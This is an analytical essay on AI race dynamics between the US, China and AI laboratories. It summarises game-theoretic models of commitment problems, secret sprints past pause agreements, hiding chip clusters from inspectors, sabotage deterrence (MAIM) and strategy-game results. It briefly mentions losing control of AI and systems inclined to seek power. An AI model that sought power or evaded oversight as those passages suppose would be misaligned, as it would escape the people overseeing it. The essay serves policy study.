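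Nuclear weapons increase the lead a state would need to dominate its rivals, since a state that can retaliate is hard to subdue even with much better AI. Turning AI into military power also takes time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, drawing on research into earlier general-purpose technologies, suggest that military strength will still depend on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and that slow progress in robotics limits how quickly AI could help to build them. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) adds that a rival needs only enough power to resist, which usually takes less time to acquire than the power to dominate. For example, the United States had the first atomic bombs in 1945 but did not gain control of the world.

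A follower can also act to shorten the lead. It can steal the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to reach only level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level five means withstanding the best-resourced states. If theft is not enough, the follower can sabotage the leader's data centres or even fire missiles at them. The closer the leader seems to dominance, the more reason the follower has to take such steps.

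Their last objection is that an intelligence explosion may not give the leader a decisive advantage. The leader must control its AI to hold that advantage, and very fast development makes losing control more likely.

These objections are strongest against the idea that a few months' lead would let one state conquer another, and weaker against the idea that it would bring economic dominance, which nuclear weapons do not prevent. A thief who steals a model is also still short of chips to run it on. Sabotage becomes harder as defences improve, and a missile strike on a nuclear power's data centre could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not regard any of their points as conclusive.

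### How large the gap is now

The American lead over China in model capabilities is small, averaging seven months, though Epoch AI has measured gaps of up to 14 months. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same lag from a Mozilla study, which also found the Chinese models far cheaper to use.

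Comparisons of test scores put the two countries closer still. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found a 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models. Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), measured a gap of 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3%.

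Gaps in test scores are hard to compare with gaps in months. On a test that both sides have nearly mastered, a 3% gap can hide a large difference in ability. The four-month lag of open-weight models equals eight points on Epoch AI's capability index. But Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. The frontier may have moved faster recently. If progress accelerates, the capability gap, which is what matters for dominance, can grow even while a follower stays the same number of months behind.

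More recent reports suggest that the lag may be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the United States restricts chips and distillation. Parekh also gives a figure of up to nine months, compared with three to six months before the November 2026 moves to block smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation at once. It is too early to tell how well the restrictions will hold.

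The gap in computing power is much wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, compared Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They estimated Horinger's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and combined this with data on Huawei's chip sales to estimate that it has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much.

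Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger data centre will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028. Epoch AI also found that the capacity of the largest data centre doubled every seven months over the two years to mid-2026. If that pace continued, Horinger's capacity would fall from 7% of the largest site's to about 3%, even after its expansion.

Comparing single sites understates what Chinese companies can use. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's access to foreign cloud computing at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That is more than ten times Horinger's capacity, though Washington is trying to close off this access. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, think China's plentiful electricity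 could also help it narrow the gap.

Chinese laboratories have stayed close with less computing power partly because reaching any given capability becomes cheaper over time. DeepSeek's R1, for example, appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and hardware eventually to let developers go beyond the present frontier without large data centres. Falling costs help the follower if dominance requires reaching a fixed level of AI, because the follower will get there soon after the leader. They help less if dominance requires a large lead, because the leader can apply the same savings to many more chips. Sytsma likewise warns that efficiency gains can close the gap in models without closing the gaps in deployment and infrastructure.

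### Acting on the belief

In Sytsma's simulations, a follower government that waits for proof that a rival's lead will last may respond too late, so it makes sense to act while the evidence is still ambiguous. Leaders and followers therefore act on their beliefs about whether a lead gives a decisive advantage, and those beliefs have consequences even if no such advantage exists.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is particularly plausible if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use its AI for domination. Nuclear deterrence can also weaken, because a country that merely believes an enemy can find its missiles has a reason to launch them sooner.

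A government could refuse or break an agreement even if it thinks that racing probably won't bring dominance. Suppose, for illustration, that mutual restraint is worth 5 to a government, and that racing alone is worth 10 if it brings dominance and 3 if it does not. Even if the government is sure that its rival will hold back, racing has the higher expected value if it puts the chance of dominance above two in seven, or about 29%.

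## Why an actor that expects to win breaks or refuses an agreement

An AI race is costly and dangerous, so a deal could leave even the likely winner better off. Similarly, war destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division would always leave both with more than they can expect from fighting. Political scientists have long puzzled over why they fight anyway. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave one reason, which is the commitment problem. A bargain that would benefit both sides fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to honour it later.

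### When power is about to shift

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traced several kinds of commitment problem to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. Suppose two states divide benefits worth 1 a year. Either state can start a war, and the winner takes all the benefits from then on, but the war permanently destroys a fraction *d* of them, here 20%. One state is rising, with a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 70% chance from next year on.

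If the two states fight now, the rising state can expect 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 a year, and the declining state 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 0.4 and 0.6. But next year the rising state could expect 0.56 from a war, so it would no longer settle for 0.4. That would leave the declining state with at most 0.44, less than the 0.56 it can expect from fighting now. It therefore attacks, although both states would prefer the original split if the rising state could be trusted to keep to it.

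If Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning, a declining state that cares enough about the future attacks when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

With *d* at 20%, the threshold is a shift of 25 percentage points, and the shift in the example is 40. If the shift were 20 points, the rising state could demand at most 0.4 next year, and the split would hold.

Under Powell's general condition, bargaining fails if what the rising side can secure by force grows from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains of the total after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. In the example, what the rising state can secure by force grows by 0.56 − 0.24 = 0.32, which exceeds the surplus of 1 − 0.24 − 0.56 = 0.2, so bargaining fails.

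A rising state can compensate its rival only while the rising state is still weak, so a faster shift leaves less time for compensation. Suppose the same 40-point shift took five years, at eight points a year, and both states valued each year's benefits 5% less than the previous year's. The rising state could keep the peace by conceding everything to its rival during those years. Even that would not be enough if the shift took four years, and an AI-driven shift might take months.

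Better information does not remove the problem. Powell points out that Britain moved towards war in 1939 as it became more certain that no concession it could accept would satisfy Hitler.

### The leader's promise and the follower's fear

A leader whose advantage is about to become decisive will soon be able to demand more than the present balance of power allows. It therefore has reason to refuse an agreement based on that balance, or to sign one and break it later. The follower can foresee this, so it gains little from the leader's promise of future moderation and has reason to act while it still can.

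In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They see two main obstacles. First, a penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a state that has gained such an advantage, so an aggressive government could behave well until it has one. Second, intentions can change if a new government takes office or the current one becomes more aggressive as dominance comes within reach.

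Public promises normally gain some credibility because leaders lose face by breaking them. Patell and Guest doubt this would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States benefited, and other countries might have little power left to punish it.

A rival's doubt can make restraint more credible. The rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether the United States would abuse it. Suppose such an advantage would raise the leader's chance of winning a war by 60 percentage points, but the follower thinks the leader has only a one-in-three chance of getting it. The expected shift is then 20 points, below the threshold of 25 in the earlier example. By the same logic, a leader that boasts of coming dominance makes an agreement harder to reach.

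Powell's formula also suggests that nuclear weapons should prevent this kind of war. If a war would destroy more than half of what is at stake, the threshold rises above 100 points, and no shift is large enough to justify an attack. But the formula assumes that war would be just as destructive after the shift. If the shift let the leader prevent nuclear retaliation, the leader could win with little damage to itself and leave the follower with nothing, so even a terrible war now might look better to the follower than waiting. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If so, the fear of a decisive advantage is more likely to lead to sabotage than to open war, because sabotage is much less destructive.

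A leader can also tire of the cost of staying ahead. In a 1953 letter quoted by Powell, President Eisenhower worried that deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. He wrote that Americans might have to consider starting a war "at the most propitious moment that we could designate". The United States never started such a war, and Eisenhower apparently believed deterrence would work.

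The same mechanism operates when striking first is an advantage, because a state that waits shifts power to its rival by giving it the chance to strike. With *d* at 20%, bargaining breaks down if striking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 points. Parties to an AI agreement could face a similar problem near the end of a race, when each month of compliance gives a rival another month to break out first. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, verification slows the race during development but causes instability at this final stage.

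### How far a secret sprint could get

Shifts in power create the commitment problem, and power shifts much less if everyone pauses. The danger is that one party secretly carries on. The lead it gains is its speed beyond what the agreement allows, multiplied by the time before its rivals detect the breach and respond. The breach succeeds if this gain is at least as large as the lead the party needs to win.

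Suppose that a decisive lead is 12 months of progress at the normal pace, that all parties have stopped, and that detecting a violation takes four months. A party that secretly resumes work at normal speed gains only four months and fails. If AI has made its research four times as fast, it gains 16 months and succeeds. Its rivals would have to detect the faster work in less than three months to stop it. If the agreement instead let everyone continue at half speed, the party would gain 3.5 months on its rivals each month, or 14 months before detection, which is still enough.

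These figures assume that the parties start even. The next table adds the United States' average seven-month lead over China and shows the cheating party's position when its rival finds out.

| Starting position | Sprint at normal speed | Sprint at four times normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Level** | 4 months ahead | 16 months ahead |
| **Leader, 7 months ahead** | 11 months ahead | 23 months ahead |
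| **Follower, 7 months behind** | 3 months behind | 9 months ahead |

Even at the normal research speed, the leader comes within a month of a decisive lead. The follower falls short of one even at four times that speed, so inspections that would stop the follower might fail to stop the leader. At four times the normal speed, the follower does overtake the leader, and fear of this may be enough to make the leader abandon the agreement.

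After detecting a breach, rivals must still restart their own programmes or force the cheat to stop. If that took two more months, the leader in the table would pass the 12-month mark at normal speed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a cheat can end up better off than if it had complied, even when monitoring exposes its secret advance.

The time available to respond to cheating can shrink during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a follower that secretly tries to reach the leader's frozen level while computing power keeps growing. This would take the follower 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year of compliance, and 5.7 months after two years. A rule that guaranteed a response within ten months would be adequate on the first day of a two-year pause but too slow a year later. The figures depend on the model's calibration, but the problem arises whenever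 chips continue to accumulate and the parties can quickly put them to use.

An actor that cheats must also hide its work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that investigators could trace all but about a million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A secret site with the power of 100,000 H100 chips, somewhat more than the estimate for Horinger, would be hard to hide, but inspectors could not completely rule out its existence.

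A project confined to hidden sites would probably have fewer chips than one working openly. If that halved its speed, four months of secret work would produce only two months of normal progress. The fourfold sprint is therefore plausible only if AI can greatly speed up research without much extra hardware, or if the cheat can misuse its declared data centres. To prevent such misuse, inspectors would need to know what those data centres are computing.

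### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Inspectors who can see enough to catch a cheat may also see things that a rival could attack or copy. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state may arm in secret while another monitors it. Monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal.

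The more a cheat stands to gain, the closer the monitoring has to be. Suppose that in each period secret arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. Success is immediately obvious to the other side, and it leaves the cheat better off by *G* than punishment would. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the other side detects it with probability τ. The most the deal can offer as a reward for compliance is its surplus, *S*. Ignoring the discount on future benefits, cheating does not pay if

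[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

For example, let λ and *k* both be 0.1 and *S* be 1. If *G* is 4, a detection rate of 22% per period is enough, but if *G* is 8, the rate must be 67%. Doubling the prize here roughly triples the detection rate needed, so a party that expects a decisive advantage needs especially close inspection.

Yet Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a side was complying, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With good enough monitoring, each side would learn of the other's arming almost at once and could respond as it would have without a deal. Neither would be militarily worse off for having signed, and both would save the cost of an arms race.

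This result is encouraging for AI agreements, but it assumes that one side can do little arming before the other reacts, which might not hold during an intelligence explosion. It also assumes that the agreement does not slow the response, but a laboratory that has stopped work during a pause may need months to restart.

One of Coe and Vaynman's historical examples of this trade-off is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections until the American invasion of 2003. The office responsible for concealing the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Full inspection might have shown that Iraq had no such weapons, but it would also have helped his enemies find him. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a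 sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They reached no such agreement on aircraft, because factories could switch quickly between civilian and military production, and only intrusive inspections could have verified a limit. Britain resisted such inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks were.

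The trade-off can sometimes be reduced. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify banned missiles without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

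Large data centres resemble the warships, since satellites can find them and they take a long time to build. The computing inside them is more like the interwar aircraft industry, because the same chips can serve customers or train a more powerful model. An inspector who examined the training code might learn methods worth copying, which particularly worries the leader. A follower may worry more that inspectors will discover how far behind it is or where its data centres are most vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that reports only whether a state is complying, though both sides would have to trust it.

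### What happened in 43 strategy games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* describes how players behaved in 43 sessions of the game *Intelligence Rising* between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams, usually of two or three people, play the US government, the Chinese government and two technology companies. The game covers the period from roughly the present until AI is as transformative as the Industrial Revolution.

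Each turn represents about two years. Every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to spend its research capacity, without knowing what the others will do. Teams can keep their choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often with dice. If the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may ask each of them privately whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is harder if the teams have put more effort into verification.

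Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. In those games, at least one team with substantial research capacity usually tried to cheat. Many negotiations began near the end of the game, too late to find terms that satisfied both governments. American elections also weakened agreements when the new president abandoned the previous strategy.

In "quite a few games", the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from completing its AI. The facilitators, who also wrote the study, came to see guarantees of each state's autonomy as critical to avoiding such attacks. But they could not say what would stop the winner from breaking those guarantees, so the commitment problem remained.

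In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns, and no team took it. But pauses that players agreed to earlier often prevented catastrophe, and the best results came when players recognised the danger early and had several turns to build trust and verification.

The games show that informed people can fall into these patterns without a script, but not how likely the patterns are in reality. The study gives no exact count of agreements or defections. It relies on the impressions of three facilitators who had also designed the game, and they filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most participants were young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans, many of whom already worked on AI risk or were training to do so. Some had to guess how Chinese leaders would behave.

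The rules may also have encouraged defection. Players knew they were in a race, the facilitator's private question reminded them they could cheat, and nobody could punish them after the last turn. Real governments and companies usually face consequences for breaking an agreement. The exception is an actor that expects an advantage so large that its rivals could never retaliate.

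## When rivals slow down out of self-interest

Rivals can slow down without a treaty. If a disaster would ruin all of them, each may prefer a slower pace, as long as slowing down does not let someone else win the race. Several papers from 2026 give conditions under which this holds, but they reach different conclusions about whether a large lead makes the leader more or less willing to slow down.

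### Two firms and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-maximising firms would keep AI development to a safe pace without government intervention. In their model, each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, from zero up to a maximum. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed below that maximum. Development is safe while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face the same yearly chance of a disaster that would permanently end both their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows.

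Suppose that firms discount future profits at 10% a year, that each firm's profits grow by 4% a year if both race, and that safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. If two firms at the threshold advance only as fast as it rises, their profits grow by 2% a year without any risk, and each firm's profit stream is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.02) = 12.5 times its current annual profit. If both race instead, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant *h* a year, the multiple is 1/(0.10 − 0.04 + *h*). The two values are equal when *h* is 0.02, so both firms do better by pacing together if the hazard from racing is above 2% a year.

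This calculation compares only the firms' payoffs when both act alike. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a firm might still gain by changing course alone, and Fudenberg and Koh derive two cutoffs that determine whether it would. Let *g* be the speed of safety as a fraction of the maximum, α the rate at which a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

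- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The 4% joint growth in the example is α − β. If α is 10% and β is 6%, the cutoffs are 2% and 5%.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | Equilibrium |
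|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 12.5 | 14.3 | Racing |
| **3%** | 12.5 | 11.1 | Either |
| **6%** | 12.5 | 8.3 | Pacing |

The lower cutoff matches the comparison of joint payoffs because each firm sees the other's progress immediately. If one firm stops pacing, its rival races too, so the first firm gets the racing payoff and no lasting lead. The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival races no matter what the leader does. By staying on the threshold, the leader avoids the hazard but gives up half of its 10% growth. It therefore gains by slowing down for a while if the hazard is above 5%.

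Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other, as in the stag hunt. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. This small loss is enough to make a profit-maximising leader race.

An annual risk of disaster that is too low to make firms pace can still be very dangerous. At 1.9% a year, racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not, but firms that raced for 20 years would face a 32% chance of a disaster. They accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted losses to society.

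Faster safety research helps because firms then give up less growth by pacing. If safety advanced at 80% of the maximum speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.8% and 2%, and a 3% hazard would rule out racing. Faster safety research helps less if the danger rises gradually with distance above the threshold. Racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

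The model assumes that firms know where the threshold is and that it rises at the same speed whatever they do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a common argument for racing that conflicts with the second assumption. According to this argument, slowing capability would also slow safety, because alignment researchers may need more capable systems to study and may need AI to help them do the work. The model also leaves out the strongest temptation to defect, since a lead raises profits but never becomes permanent control. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might extend to competition between the United States and China, but the model does not include the decisive strategic advantage that a government might expect from winning.

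### The leader's restraint erodes its lead

In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up with the leader, and only then do both firms pace. The leader anticipates this and chooses when to let the follower catch up. If safety is far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting for it, so the leader never stops racing. If safety is closer, the leader may stop immediately or race a little further first.

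Suppose the leader is on the threshold with a lead equal to seven months of full-speed progress. If it slows to half speed while the follower races, the follower catches up in 14 months. With the figures above and a hazard of 3%, the leader still chooses to slow down, because doing so is worth 12.1 times its current annual profit, compared with 11.1 times for racing on. A larger lead makes slowing down less attractive, because the leader's advantage shrinks for longer before the follower catches up. The two options are worth the same at a lead of about 2.4 years, and a leader further ahead than that refuses to slow down.

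The follower has a reason not to slow down early, since doing so would lengthen the catching-up period and make the leader less willing to wait. A follower that races during the leader's slowdown has therefore not necessarily rejected restraint. Self-interested pacing weakens the leader's position instead of entrenching it, because the leader gives up its lead for safety.

### Secret progress and the problem of stopping first

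This restraint depends on firms seeing each other's progress. But a laboratory may use a new model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag during which a new capability is invisible to the rival and brings neither profit nor risk. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead before its rival can respond. The rival then starts racing too, but the first firm keeps its lead and the higher profits that come with it until a disaster ends them.

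Pacing fails with any lag when the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag when it is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, pacing can survive lags only up to a maximum. In the example, the paper's formula puts that maximum at five months if the hazard is 2.1%, about 2.2 years if it is 2.5%, and 4.8 years if it is 3%. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. These times are long because the example assumes slow growth. If every rate in it were ten times as high, each maximum lag would be a tenth as long. The maximum in the middle case would then be about three months, which a laboratory could easily exceed by holding back a release.

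Firms can thus gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using evaluators who work inside the laboratories, such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. These evaluators would reduce the lag without changing when firms release their products.

Monitoring can also give a firm a reason to wait for its rival to stop first. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm that stops cannot start again. When the risk is high, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. If each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped, this becomes a war of attrition, in which both firms want everyone to stop but neither wants to go first. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing forever can be an equilibrium if monitoring is slow. If monitoring is fast enough, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, and how far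 they overshoot depends on how long detection takes. But faster detection also makes it more attractive to wait for proof that the rival has stopped. A verification system would therefore work better if both firms agreed to stop on the same date than if one were invited to stop first.

Firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can cause premature deployment when moving first is an advantage, but can also lead firms to delay and let others experiment first. The second effect slows the followers but not the leader.

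### Four worlds for two states

Roussel and colleagues model two states instead of firms, and each state makes a single choice instead of adjusting continuously. A state either pauses, which in the model means taking full precautions, or races, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if that state wins. The model sets the benefit of winning safely at 1 and measures the harm of a catastrophe relative to it. That harm and the capability gap determine which of four "worlds" the states are in.

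- In *Preemption*, both race.
- In *Trust*, both prefer a mutual pause, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the follower races.
- In *Safe Harmony*, both pause.

The next table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all contest in which the route to superintelligence is moderately uncertain. It gives the range of costs that produces each world. In the last column, the leader has an 82% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

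| World | Cost of catastrophe, rivals level | Cost of catastrophe, leader well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Preemption** | Below 0.76 | Below 0.15 |
| **Trust** | 0.76 to 2.16 | Does not occur |
| **Subversion** | Does not occur | 0.15 to 1.88 |
| **Safe Harmony** | Above 2.16 | Above 1.88 |

A leader that is well ahead will pause alone even if it has little fear of catastrophe. In Subversion, pausing lowers its chance of winning from 82% to 68%, because the follower gains speed by skipping precautions. It also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 5%, because a catastrophe can then happen only if the reckless follower wins. The follower joins the pause only if it considers a catastrophe nearly twice as bad as victory is good. When the rivals are level, a mutual pause becomes possible with less than half as much concern about catastrophe, but only if they trust each other.

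In Roussel and colleagues' model, a wide lead makes the leader more willing to hold back, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it makes the leader less willing. Roussel and colleagues let a state that pauses go on to win, and the leader's chance of winning is 82% whether both states pause or both race, so it gives up nothing by agreeing to a mutual pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium, the leader loses its whole advantage if it holds back. A leader's enthusiasm for a pause is therefore stronger evidence that it fears disaster when the pause lets the follower catch up than when it protects the leader's position.

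The same feature weakens the paper's case for a moratorium. A state that can pause and still win is developing superintelligence carefully, whereas a prohibition would stop either side from winning. The results also depend on the 15% risk, a judgement based on surveys of researchers, whose median estimate of extinction risk is nearer 5%. At a 5% risk, a mutual pause between level rivals requires a cost of at least 1.2 instead of 0.76. Halving the model's measure of uncertainty about how to build superintelligence also raises the minimum, to 1.6, because a state that knows what it needs can be more confident that a sprint will succeed.

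Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the cost as high. They cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England and the safety institutes that several countries then set up. Most of this evidence shows concern, and founding an institute is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a race. They also acknowledge that they assume both states agree on the cost. If only the leader fears a catastrophe, the likely result is Subversion.

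### The race as a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman think the race is already a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. Holding back is then the better choice if a state thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will do the same. In the earlier stag hunt, that chance had to be more than two thirds.

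These payoffs assume that winning is worth little, given the dangers of attack, loss of control and concentrated power. A state could avoid attack only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know about the project, or thought they could win themselves. But the argument for racing assumes that states do understand this. A project of this size would also be hard to hide, and no state in a close race could be sure of winning.

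Katzke and Futerman concede that a rational state may race even at the risk of human extinction. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build it. Restraint becomes rational only when the choice is between a race and an agreement that binds both sides. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not rule out racing either. They take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to, but argue that no rival is certain to race and that one state's racing makes its rival more likely to do so.

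The danger of concentrated power is the weakest part of the argument because the officials who would hold that power may welcome it, even though it threatens their country's citizens and constitution. Katzke and Futerman develop the point mainly for a liberal democracy, and it gives an authoritarian government much less reason to slow down.

Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about verification, because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and to stay separate from the wider economy until it is finished. Both conditions make arms control easier. But the companies nearest to superintelligence build general-purpose models and sell them to millions of customers. Katzke and Futerman accept that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

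### Restraint under threat of sabotage

A state that does not trust its rival's promise to slow down may still expect the rival to do so out of fear. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version of this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival close to superintelligence would disable the project, by covert sabotage or cyberattack if possible and by physical attack as a last resort. If every major power expects this, none has much to gain from racing.

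This arrangement would address the commitment problem directly. The follower does not have to trust a dominant leader to behave well, because it acts before the leader becomes dominant. Like a common ceiling, the arrangement stops whoever comes too close to dominance and leaves others free to catch up below that level. It gives a follower with good spies and hackers something close to a veto, which a leader has good reason to resent. Competing companies cannot use it because they cannot lawfully sabotage each other.

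Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise several objections. An attack on a data centre does not stop algorithms and chips from improving elsewhere, so deterrence can delay progress but probably not end it. Leading projects may also become too secure to hack, and even countries at war have rarely used cyberattacks to do severe, targeted damage. If sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a government might fire them at the wrong data centre because its rival was hiding its work. Deterrence also requires governments to believe in it in advance, since a leader that does not expect an attack will not slow down to avoid one.

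A long standoff could also make the AI itself more dangerous, because rivals would want systems that can prevail over a powerful enemy, and such systems may be more inclined to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence deserves study because it could buy time for safety research. An open race also risks nuclear escalation, and they cannot say which risk is greater.

Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the premise that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, the threat of sabotage will arise whether or not anyone recommends it, and policy can only make it more or less stable. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, similarly reads the original paper as first a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival, and then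 a recommendation. The forecast is plausible for a state that is sure its rival is about to succeed, but much less plausible for one that sees only a gradual rise in capability, with no obvious moment to risk a war.

### What makes three laboratories race

Governments might leave each other alone for fear of an attack, but laboratories in the same country need another reason to slow down. Gan uses the model of three racing laboratories to measure how far laboratories are from having such a reason.

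In that model a month's delay lowers the total hazard, and Gan asks how large the reduction must be before a laboratory accepts the delay. Under a common rule that maximises joint payoffs, it need only exceed the monthly discount rate *r*. For a laboratory racing against others, it must exceed

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three laboratories, *r* at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the racing laboratory demands a reduction of about 8.3 percentage points for each month, 33 times what the common rule requires.

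Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of that total. Another 0.5 arise because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. The remaining 7.5 come from competition for the prize, in which a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. The table shows what happens if one of these causes is removed.

| Situation | Reduction demanded per month of delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
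|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 8.3 points | 50% | 75% |
| **Each laboratory counts all the hazard it adds** | 2.75 points | 3.1% | 33% |
| **Speed does not affect who wins the prize** | 0.75 points | 0.33% | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 6% |

Either change alone removes most of the risk, because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the hazard also triples the weight it gives to every private gain from speed. The contest's share of the fall in risk from 75% to 6% therefore depends on which force one removes first. Its share is 91% if one removes the contest first and 39% if one removes it second. Gan averages the two to get 65%.

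The 7.5 points are the part of the assumed racing speed left over after accounting for impatience and the neglected hazard. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the total reduction required falls from 8.3 points to 1.7. The calculation is a reason to think that competition for customers matters a great deal, but it cannot show that laboratories behave this way.

### One laboratory's restraint, and the White House Accord

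If one laboratory in Gan's model cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Smaller cuts may have no effect on rivals or may even lead them to speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what each laboratory would keep without winning it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, since their model implies that rivals should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds*.

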